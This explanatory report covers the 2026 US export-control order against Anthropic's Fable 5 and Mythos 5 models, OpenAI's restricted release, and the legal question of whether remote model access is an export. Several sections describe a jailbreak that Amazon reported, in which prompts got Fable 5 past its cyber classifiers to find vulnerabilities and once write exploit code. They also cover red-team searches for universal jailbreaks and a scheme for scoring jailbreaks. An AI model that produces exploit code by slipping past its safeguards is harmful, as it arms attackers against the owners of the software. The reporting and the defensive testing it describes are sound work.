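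The service also thought the process could help agencies find vulnerabilities and routes to misuse earlier, and help companies work more closely with defence and civilian agencies on security. But companies might face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-team results, and the government systems that held this information could attract attackers. The order provided no new money, so agencies would have to pay for the work from existing budgets.

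Developers that already worked with CAISI were probably unlikely to refuse at first. A developer is more likely to refuse when it expects bad results or is racing a competitor to release, which is also when the government would most want to see the model. Under Section 3, officials can only try to persuade the developer in such cases, and they would need another law to compel it.

By late June, according to a Politico report cited by The Next Web (2026), executives at frontier AI companies considered the administration's ad hoc oversight more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed, and were now asking for formal regulation. Two weeks earlier, Commerce had used its export powers against Anthropic.

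## The licence order against Anthropic, 12 to 30 June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June, Commerce allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, after Anthropic added a safeguard and made commitments about future models. The dispute was about access to the models rather than possession of their weights, because Anthropic offered both only remotely.

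### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public. Separate AI systems called *classifiers* check its conversations for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts at distillation. When they detect one of these, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

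Mythos 5 had no such cyber safeguards. Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, the group of organisations that had been using Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws. The group had about 200 members in early June, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Anyone who fully bypassed Fable 5's cyber safeguards would in effect have had Mythos 5's hacking abilities.

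Before the launch, Anthropic paid outside researchers to look for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that lets someone use a model as if its safeguards did not exist. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thought such jailbreaks were probably impossible to rule out, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch them in time. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks.

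The US government had also tested Fable 5, but accounts differ on whether it approved the launch. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had approved it. The AI Corner's *The US government switched off Anthropic’s most powerful model* reports that an administration official told Axios the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

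### Amazon's report

Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, found a way to make Fable 5 give restricted information about cyberattacks. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June, according to several news accounts cited in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s* (Nolan, 2026). A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon has not confirmed this.

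Officials then held several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that the bypass was narrow. David Sacks, the White House adviser who had objected to the May draft of the executive order, later wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Other officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking for cooperation and used export controls as a last resort. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company got 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing before then about a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if the deadline came at the end of a long day of calls.

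Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, but it could not establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access with the company.

### The letter of 12 June

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on a Friday and took effect immediately. Until further notice, the company had to apply for a licence before exporting, reexporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a copy of a Bloomberg report, quotes this passage. The requirement covered deemed exports, so Anthropic could not let its own foreign employees use the models, even in San Francisco. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations.

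Lutnick cited both the clause on military intelligence that lets BIS require a licence by notice and an ECRA provision for interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the ECRA provision before. Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. The Harvard Law Review pointed out that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

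The order went far beyond that danger. The military-intelligence rule concerns a short list of countries, but the order applied the same licence requirement to a nurse in Canada as to an intelligence officer in China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, considers the reported hacking abilities a factual basis for the concern but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

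The AI Diffusion Rule covered model weights, but Lutnick's letter named the models themselves, and Commerce applied it to people who only sent the models questions. One of Anthropic's customers filed a lawsuit on 23 June over whether Commerce can treat such use as an export.

### The shutdown

The order did not restrict US citizens or permanent residents. To keep serving them, Anthropic would have had to verify the citizenship or residency of every user, including each employee of its business customers. It said it could not do this in real time, and disabled both models that evening. Its other models stayed available.

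Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would comply with the order but called it a misunderstanding. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, and that the demonstration it had seen found a few minor, known flaws. Anthropic argued that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by law.

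More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking Commerce to lift the restrictions. The number of signatories later passed 120, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. British member of parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. French politicians argued that their country should not depend on AI that a foreign government could switch off.

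Anthropic's technical staff met officials at Commerce on 15 June, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross joined them, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Co-founder Tom Brown took part in later talks with Lutnick. Amodei kept a low profile in the negotiations, and people familiar with them told Wingrove and Metz that this had reduced friction.

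### Mythos 5 returns for listed partners

On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Commerce had evaluated the models' "diversion risks", meaning the risk that they would reach people the government wanted to keep them from or be used in ways it wanted to prevent. Lutnick had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place. Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in an annex to the letter, to those organisations' foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Anthropic described the organisations as US operators and defenders of critical infrastructure.

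The table shows when Anthropic needed a licence under the three letters.

| User and model | From 12 June | From 26 June | From 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign engineer at Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Yes | No | No |
| Foreign engineer at Anthropic, Fable 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Foreign employee of a listed partner, Mythos 5 | Yes | No | No |
| Foreign company not on the list, Mythos 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
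| Hospital in Britain, Fable 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| US citizen in Ohio, Fable 5 | No, but Anthropic had switched it off | No, but it was still off | No |

Commerce cleared the version with fewer safeguards first, probably because officials could check a short list of organisations, whereas the safety of Fable 5 depended on its classifiers holding up against anyone who signed up. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. He did not explain what Anthropic had done to reduce the risk of diversion.

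### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models the same day, to about 20 companies that the government had approved. Cairncross's office and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked OpenAI to limit the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. Lutnick had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, two days earlier, and wanted to make sure all the relevant agencies had tested and approved the model. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

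OpenAI had been showing the government GPT-5.6 for about a month. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had thought it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect officials to approve each customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called the limits a short-term step and said such a process should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI assessed Sol, the strongest version, as better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks.

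Anthropic received an order with penalties attached, while OpenAI received a request. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its limits as voluntary. Still, Altman had just seen Commerce use its powers against a competitor. Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House cleared a general release after further tests and talks, and that OpenAI set it for 9 July.

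### What Anthropic changed and who tested it

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, gives the company's fullest account of the bypass. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

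Although Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, they are good evidence that Amazon's examples did not involve abilities unique to Fable 5. They are weaker evidence about what a skilled attacker could have obtained by developing the method further.

Anthropic considered the bypass minor because its classifiers block more than clearly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits. They also block ambiguous requests, such as one to find vulnerabilities, which could come from an attacker or a defender, and some that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A jailbreak that works only on the probably harmless requests, or sometimes on ambiguous ones too, does not unlock the abilities Anthropic most wants to protect. But Anthropic classes finding vulnerabilities as ambiguous rather than harmless, so officials had some reason to take the report seriously.

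Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests. But the classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This supports the decision to let Fable 5 return, but if the old safeguards were also that strong, it is unclear why Commerce had needed a worldwide order.

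### The withdrawal and its conditions

Lutnick announced on 30 June that BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by both models and withdrawn the 12 June controls. He also wrote that Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). No law required such approval before a model's release. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July and continued to coordinate with the government on giving Mythos 5 to its other domestic and foreign partners.

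In his letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The commitments therefore had more force than CAISI's ordinary voluntary agreements.

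Anthropic made more detailed promises of its own:

- **Early access:** Government testers would get models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, before broad release. Anthropic's staff would work alongside them.
- **Information:** Anthropic would tell the government about significant jailbreaks and misuse, and share new safeguards for independent testing.
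- **Resources:** It would set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
- **Common standards:** It would help develop a voluntary standard for testing and security across the industry.

Anthropic did not say how many days of access it would give, or whether testers would receive weights. It also proposed that developers score jailbreaks on four criteria: how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them. The Amazon bypass would score low on the first criterion if weaker models can do the same things. Governments had no agreed standard of this kind for deciding when a jailbreak justified intervention.

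### Questions from Congress

On 18 June, while both models were still off, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026) contains the full list. Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu wanted to know, among other things:

- what facts supported the finding of a military-intelligence risk, and who had carried out the technical evaluations;
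- whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had tested them against the same standard;
- whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem before the order;
- whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in ECRA's provisions on emerging technology;
- what criteria would decide when access could return, and who would make the decision.

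They asked for answers by 26 June. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, addressed some of the same points at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July, according to S&P Global (2026). He testified that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. BIS can impose a licence requirement through an is-informed letter without formal approval from the State, Defense or Energy departments, but those departments review any application the company then makes for a licence.

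Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about Jassy's reported warning. Kessler would not confirm it. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When Jayapal pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said CAISI was the part of Commerce that assesses models. It is unclear from his reported answers what CAISI had tested before 12 June, or whether it had recommended a licence requirement.

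Another Democrat, Ami Bera, asked how the government could make the next developer come forward if the review was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's process. A developer that declines a review therefore risks BIS imposing a licence requirement under ECRA.

### Emergency measure or improvisation

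Defenders of the order could point to how dangerous the model might be without its safeguards, which is why Anthropic itself had kept Mythos Preview from the public. If a trusted company reported that the public version's safeguards had failed, any delay would give attackers more time. The executive order provided no way to stop a release, so an is-informed letter was one of the few tools that could work within hours. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argued that if the safeguards were easy to bypass, Fable 5 could pose the kind of risks that would prompt government intervention in other technologies. Commerce also lifted the controls in under three weeks, once Anthropic had fixed the reported problem.

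Critics thought the order was improvised, and some suspected a grudge. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A senior Pentagon official had publicly called Amodei "a liar". Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, said he could not tell whether the order was an attempt to use the law to attack Anthropic or extreme hawkishness on national security. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official instead blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns.

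The evidence that Commerce improvised is stronger than the evidence that it retaliated. It used a rule about particular countries to impose a worldwide restriction, gave Anthropic few details, and announced no criteria for lifting the order. The government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later suggests that it was worried about Mythos-level capability from any developer. But OpenAI had been cooperating for weeks and had not yet released its model, so the comparison cannot show whether officials would have been as severe with a company they liked better.

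Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that, even if the technical case was sound, the government had no trusted process for checking one company's claim about another's product or for choosing a proportionate remedy. Amazon's claim led to a worldwide shutdown within about a day, and Anthropic's comparison with other models came out only after the government had acted. Rasser thinks an observer could reasonably see personal animosity as a factor, but he does not base his criticism on it.

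## Whether access to a model is an export

When someone in Paris queries an AI model on an American server, the weights stay in the United States and only text crosses the border. Lawyers disagree about whether the developer has exported anything. Commerce assumed that it had in its order of 12 June 2026, which required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. In opinions going back to 2009, BIS had taken the opposite view of software that people use remotely. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, took the question to court but dropped its case after Commerce withdrew the order, so the court never ruled on it.

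### The two powers Lutnick cited

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied partly on section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which requires Commerce to control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Commerce may do this through interim controls, such as informing a person that an export needs a licence, which is what Lutnick did. The section isn't limited to particular countries, so it supports a worldwide requirement better than his other ground does.

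But this power covers only technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public notice and comment. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect American research, and whether controls would limit the technology's spread abroad. Cremean (2026), a law journal article on AI controls under ECRA, argues that such controls must be narrow and that regulators must weigh how well they would work.

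House members raised this point in the letter from Rep. Liccardo's office. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later testified that an is-informed letter needs no interagency review. That may be true of BIS's ordinary letters, but under section 4817 the interagency process determines which technologies the power covers. Commerce could reply that an interim control is useless in an emergency if officials must finish a public consultation first. Commerce had never used the provision before, so no earlier case showed which reading is right.

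Lutnick's other ground was the EAR's military intelligence rule, section 744.22. BIS wrote it in January 2021 to implement ECRA's requirement to control activities connected with foreign military intelligence services. The rule applies to Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and to two groups of countries that include Iran, North Korea and Cuba. It also covers those countries' military-intelligence organisations operating elsewhere, but only those identified in the rule.

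The best argument for a worldwide licence under this rule is that the risk of diversion extends beyond those countries. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account with a Canadian address, so a licence requirement for users in China alone would be easy to evade. The rule lets BIS act on a risk of diversion, but only for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers (in-country)", according to the text from BIS. Commerce could argue that two named models from one company are specific enough, but the order covered every foreign recipient in every country, whatever the intended use. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the order even cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time.

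BIS has usually written narrower is-informed letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes earlier letters that required licences for semiconductor exports to particular parties in China. In 2025, BIS sent Nvidia a letter about exports to China, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

Both powers also cover only exports, reexports and transfers. Phillips-Robins (2026), in *Why Commerce's Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed*, objected to the order first on the ground that a customer's use of a hosted model involves no "export" for Commerce to restrict. If he is right, the order cannot lawfully restrict ordinary users' access, however dangerous the model is.

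Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists the activities the letter covered: export, reexport, in-country transfer and release. These are existing categories in the EAR, and the letter added no new definition, so the order's legality depends on whether remote use fits one of them.

### Four cases

The table applies the EAR to four things Anthropic might have done with Fable 5 while the order was in force.

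| Action | What the recipient gets | Relevant rule | Is it a controlled export? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights to a server in Toronto | The weights | Sending an item out of the United States | Yes |
| Giving the weights to an Indian engineer in San Francisco | The weights | Deemed export to India | Very probably |
| Answering a prompt from Paris | An answer | Sending or releasing technology | Disputed |
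| Posting the weights on an open website | The weights, which anyone can download | Exclusion for published material | Probably not |

The **Toronto server** is the simplest case because a file leaves the country. The rule on sending items abroad covers both technology and software, so it applies whichever the weights are. The exception for encrypted storage would not have applied, because Anthropic would have had to decrypt the weights to run the model there.

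An export doesn't always need a licence. The June order required one for any destination, including Canada. Without the order, whether an export needed a licence would have depended on ECCN 4E091, the control-list entry for weights, which Commerce was not enforcing.

If an engineer in San Francisco is an Indian citizen on a work visa, the deemed-export rule treats giving her a file of model weights as an export to India, even if the file never leaves the building. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself. Giving someone access to weights is probably a release, according to the Harvard Law Review.

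Anthropic might be able to give the engineer the weights without making a deemed export, because the deemed-export rule does not cover object code, and weights resemble object code in that people can't easily read them. Even if a court treated weights as object code, copying them to Toronto would still be an export. BIS classified weights as technology when it added them to the control list, which supports Commerce's position.

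Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights would affect this kind of employee. In the short term, it could shut out researchers whom Anthropic needed to fix the reported problem, and in the long term, make it harder for American developers to hire foreign staff. An engineer who uses the finished model only through a chat window and never handles the weights is legally more like the user in Paris.

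The prompt from Paris is a harder case because it isn't obvious what the exported item would be. No part of the model leaves the server. The answer does cross the border, but most answers contain nothing that BIS controls.

The user's location matters too. If a French tourist sends the same prompt from Chicago to a server in Virginia, nothing leaves the United States. Commerce would have to use the deemed-export rule and show that answering the question released controlled technology to the tourist. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that this reasoning makes access to an AI capability comparable to receiving controlled technical knowledge.

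Posting the weights makes them available to the most people, but it also gives the developer the best claim to be outside the EAR entirely, because section 734.7 excludes published material.

### The case against counting access as an export

BIS issued advisory opinions on cloud computing in 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Mayer Brown's summary, BIS does not consider remote access to software an export if no technology or source code changes hands. An American company exports software when a Canadian architect downloads its design program, but not when she uses the program in her browser while it runs on a server in Virginia.

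An AI model that people use through an API looks much like the design program in the browser. Companies have widely relied on the three opinions, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

The opinions are good evidence of how BIS understood its rules, but they don't have the force of a regulation, and BIS can change its interpretation. BIS could also point out that it wrote them before any online service could find and exploit software flaws on request. A court would probably still expect BIS to explain why companies could no longer rely on them. Mayer Brown's description of the letter suggests that Lutnick assumed he had the power.

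The word "release" is a further obstacle to treating access as an export, because an inspection is a release only if it reveals technology or source code. When BIS revised the definitions in 2016, it explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" isn't necessarily enough, and neither is potential access to technology. For instance, a visitor who walks past a machine tool in a factory may learn nothing about how to build one. The Harvard Law Review applies the same reasoning to people who use Fable 5.

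The point about potential access is the weaker part of this comparison. It best describes someone who could open a controlled file but doesn't, such as a system administrator, whereas Fable 5's users do use the model. The stronger point is that using Fable 5, even for a year, reveals nothing about how the model is built, including its weights.

The exclusion for object code supports a similar argument. An American company can give a finished program to a foreign colleague in the United States without making a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from it. The Harvard Law Review argues that if this possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distilling a model shouldn't make giving access to it one.

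This argument is stronger for the tourist in Chicago than for the user in Paris, because the exclusion applies only to deemed exports. A company that sends object code to France has exported it, but the user in Paris, like the tourist, doesn't receive object code.

Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein also cite the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. They reason that Congress would not need the bill if BIS already had the power. This is a fair inference but not proof, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already claims.

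These arguments don't mean that export controls apply only to physical goods. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes that the 1990s encryption disputes settled that the government can control intangible code. In June, the government for the first time subjected a continuously available online service to rules about separate transfers of an identifiable item.

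### The case for counting it

The policy argument for controlling access is that a foreign government can use a model to do harm without having its weights. A foreign intelligence service looking for flaws in a power company's software, for example, only needs Fable 5 to answer its questions. Reddie thinks the most strategically important risks of advanced AI come from its use rather than its possession. If so, a control that covers the Toronto server but not a hostile government's account leaves much of the danger unaddressed.

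To turn this into a legal argument, Commerce has to connect use of a model with some item that the EAR covers. One connection is distillation, in which a rival can use a model's answers to reproduce some of its abilities. Commerce could argue that access eventually has the same effect as a release, and Anthropic's own warnings about distillation would support that argument.

Distillation takes a very large number of questions, so the argument could justify limits on bulk use or on customers who appear to be training a rival model, but it applies poorly to a single prompt from a nurse in Paris. BIS considered distillation in the AI Diffusion Rule and still did not restrict remote access.

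Rozenshtein suggests a different connection, in which the model's answer is the exported item. The EAR's definition of technology covers information necessary to develop or use certain items, and he gives equipment and software for cyberattacks as examples of items that BIS might control. Suppose a user in Paris asks for help with a controlled attack program, and the model replies with the missing design information. That reply could count as technology, and the developer has sent it to France. Commerce would not need to show that the user had received any part of the model.

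The theory works best for a few dangerous answers. For each one, Commerce would have to identify a controlled item and show that the answer was closely enough connected to it. ECRA defines technology as information "necessary" to develop, produce or use something. Mayer Brown contrasts this with "required", a term that BIS defines more narrowly in its regulations and uses in many control-list entries. Under either word, being vaguely useful to a hacker isn't enough. Answers that only repeat published information would generally be outside the EAR as well, and Anthropic said that the flaws in the demonstration it saw were already public.

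The theory also doesn't easily justify blocking every answer, since a French user who asks for a soup recipe receives no controlled technology. Rozenshtein concludes that Commerce would have to defend a complete ban as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers. The case would then depend partly on disputed facts, such as the severity of the bypass that Amazon reported.

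The Harvard Law Review has two further objections. The first is that Lutnick required a licence for the models without mentioning particular kinds of answer or the controlled items those answers might help to develop. A narrower letter could have met this objection by requiring a licence only for specified kinds of cyber assistance. The second is that answers the model hasn't yet written resemble the "potential access" that BIS excluded in 2016.

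Commerce could also have tried to treat the model itself as technology. This would have been new, because the AI Diffusion Rule controlled weights and did not address whether a whole model counted as technology. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording back to at least 1996, long before the question of classifying chatbots arose. Even if a model is technology, Commerce would still have to show that the developer sends or releases the model when the model answers a question.

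The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis for many US sanctions, covers services more directly than ECRA does. It applies to transactions and to property in which foreigners have an interest, and the Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud-based services to Russia. But BIS gets its export powers from ECRA, so it can't simply adopt the Treasury's broader reading of IEEPA. The Treasury also has no close equivalent of the is-informed letter, and IEEPA contains an exemption that a developer could use in its defence.

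### Publication and free speech

If Anthropic had posted Fable 5's weights on an open website, people in Toronto, Paris and Beijing could have downloaded them. Under section 734.7, the published weights would no longer have been subject to the EAR, so section 744.22, which applies only to items subject to the EAR, would not have covered those downloads.

Commerce might have argued that the weights were still unpublished when Anthropic uploaded them, and that the upload itself broke the order. Either way, the example shows that the regulations depend much more on whether a model's weights are secret than on whether the model is dangerous.

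According to the Harvard Law Review, the same exclusion gave Anthropic a plausible defence for Fable 5 as it was, because the model was so widely available. This is harder to accept, because Anthropic kept the weights secret. Hundreds of millions of people could use its service, but none could copy the model or pass it on.

The defence becomes stronger if Commerce insists that answering a prompt releases the model. Anthropic could then reply that it had released Fable 5 to anyone who signed up, which looks much like publishing it. Anthropic could not have made this argument for Mythos 5, because only selected organisations had access to it.

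The exclusion reflects First Amendment values of free access to information, and a developer could also invoke the First Amendment directly. Around 2000, some federal courts held that source code can be protected speech because programmers use it to communicate ideas. Weights are a harder case, since people can't read them that way. A model's answers are easier to defend because they are mostly ordinary text, and requiring government permission before someone sends or receives text resembles a prior restraint on speech. The government would probably answer that it was controlling what a dangerous tool can do, not the ideas it expresses. A French user in Paris generally couldn't claim First Amendment rights, but Anthropic or an American customer could.

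IEEPA's exemption for *informational materials*, known as the Berman Amendment, has a similar purpose. It stops the president from using IEEPA to block trade in things such as books and films. According to the Harvard Law Review, Fable 5 and its answers are arguably informational materials too.

The Review describes the amendment as a limit on IEEPA that the EAR lacks. But a clause of ECRA, 50 U.S.C. 4813(b), generally prevents Commerce from using ECRA to control items that IEEPA exempts. A company could therefore raise the amendment against an export-control order. It would still have to persuade a court that a commercial AI service belongs in the same category as a book and that none of the amendment's exceptions applied.

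### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Legion LegalTech, of San Jose, California, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. It had a contractual right to use Fable 5 in its product, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. They lost access on 12 June. On 23 June, Legion sued the government in the federal district court in Washington, DC (case number 1:26-cv-02225). It asked the court to cancel the order and to issue a preliminary injunction blocking its enforcement during the case. Anthropic was not a party.

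According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion's main claim was that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act. Legion argued that equating remote access with a release did not follow from ECRA or from the EAR's definition of an export. It also made the informational-materials argument. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion also argued in its complaint that no existing export classification covered access to models in the cloud, and that all frontier models could review code for vulnerabilities in the way that had worried the government.

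Legion was a useful plaintiff for testing the order because its Canadian developers were foreign persons in a country that the military-intelligence rule doesn't list, and they had an ordinary commercial reason to use the model. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because a small company that falls behind during a suspension may not be able to catch up.

Legion also had to show that the government had caused this harm, since Anthropic had switched off the models. Legion wrote that Anthropic "took no independent action" and had complied only under the threat of penalties. That argument is convincing for the Canadian developers, whom the order covered, but a little less so for Legion's American staff, because the order did not restrict US citizens.

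The claim under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) faced a separate obstacle, because 50 U.S.C. 4821 exempts government actions under ECRA from the APA's judicial review provisions. The government could have asked the court to dismiss the claim without deciding whether the order was reasonable. Courts can still consider whether an agency has exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution, so the court was more likely to consider Legion's argument about the meaning of "export".

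Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week after Legion sued, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Legion dropped the case after international access returned, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, confirmed in a notice dated 31 July, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

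Legion could have tried to continue the case. Courts sometimes keep hearing a dispute after the government withdraws the measure at issue, particularly if the government could easily bring it back, and Lutnick had reserved the right to do that. But Legion had regained access and no longer urgently needed an injunction. A plaintiff who voluntarily drops a case for the first time can ordinarily sue again, so Legion's decision does not necessarily prevent a later challenge if Commerce issues a similar order.

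Anthropic was in the best position to challenge the order but chose to negotiate. HSF Kramer recommends that other companies consider the same approach, because cooperation may restore access sooner than a lawsuit. But every successful negotiation leaves the legal question open for the next company.

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in court for designating it a supply-chain risk. A federal judge ruled in Anthropic's favour in August, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided appeals court panel later sided with the Pentagon. These cases concern what the military may buy and don't determine whether a foreign customer's use of a model is an export.

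### What a ruling would settle

A court could have ruled for Legion without deciding what counts as an export, by finding that a worldwide order was not limited to "specific exports" or that Commerce had skipped the process for identifying emerging technologies. Commerce could then have issued a narrower letter, such as one covering users in China and Russia, and the argument about remote access would have started again.

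A ruling that remote access is not an export under the regulations would have gone further, because BIS could no longer have relied on the existing definitions to stop a developer from answering foreign customers' prompts. But BIS writes those definitions, so it could have tried to change them. A ruling that ECRA does not let BIS control remote access would have left the matter to Congress. Neither ruling would have affected BIS's power over weights that a company copies to Toronto or gives to a foreign engineer.

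A government win could have affected companies well beyond Anthropic. On the broad reading that Mayer Brown describes, any company that provides cloud-based AI to foreign customers, or employs foreign staff to develop and maintain it, might need licences. On a narrower reading, BIS was concerned only with models that can produce offensive cyber capabilities. Even if a court had ruled that access can be an export, developers would not have known which models BIS would control, because Commerce announced no threshold in June.

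Commerce could answer that question without a court. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS identify the technical features that worry it and publish a temporary control-list entry, which would apply the same threshold to every developer. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, raised a related concern at the July hearing where Kessler defended the order. S&P Global reported his complaint that major policies increasingly take the form of private letters to individual companies. A public entry would address that complaint, but BIS would still need the legal authority to apply it to people who only use a model remotely.

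## The unpublished review framework, August to December 2026

On 3 August 2026, the White House said it had finalised the voluntary review framework that President Trump had ordered in June, but it did not publish the text. Most of what the public knows about it comes from unnamed officials and people who told reporters about private meetings. In September, the administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US agencies test new models before Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) did. It reportedly dropped the request in October. Critics call the framework a licensing system in practice, because developers saw in June what Commerce could do to one of them.

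### What officials disclosed and what reporters learned

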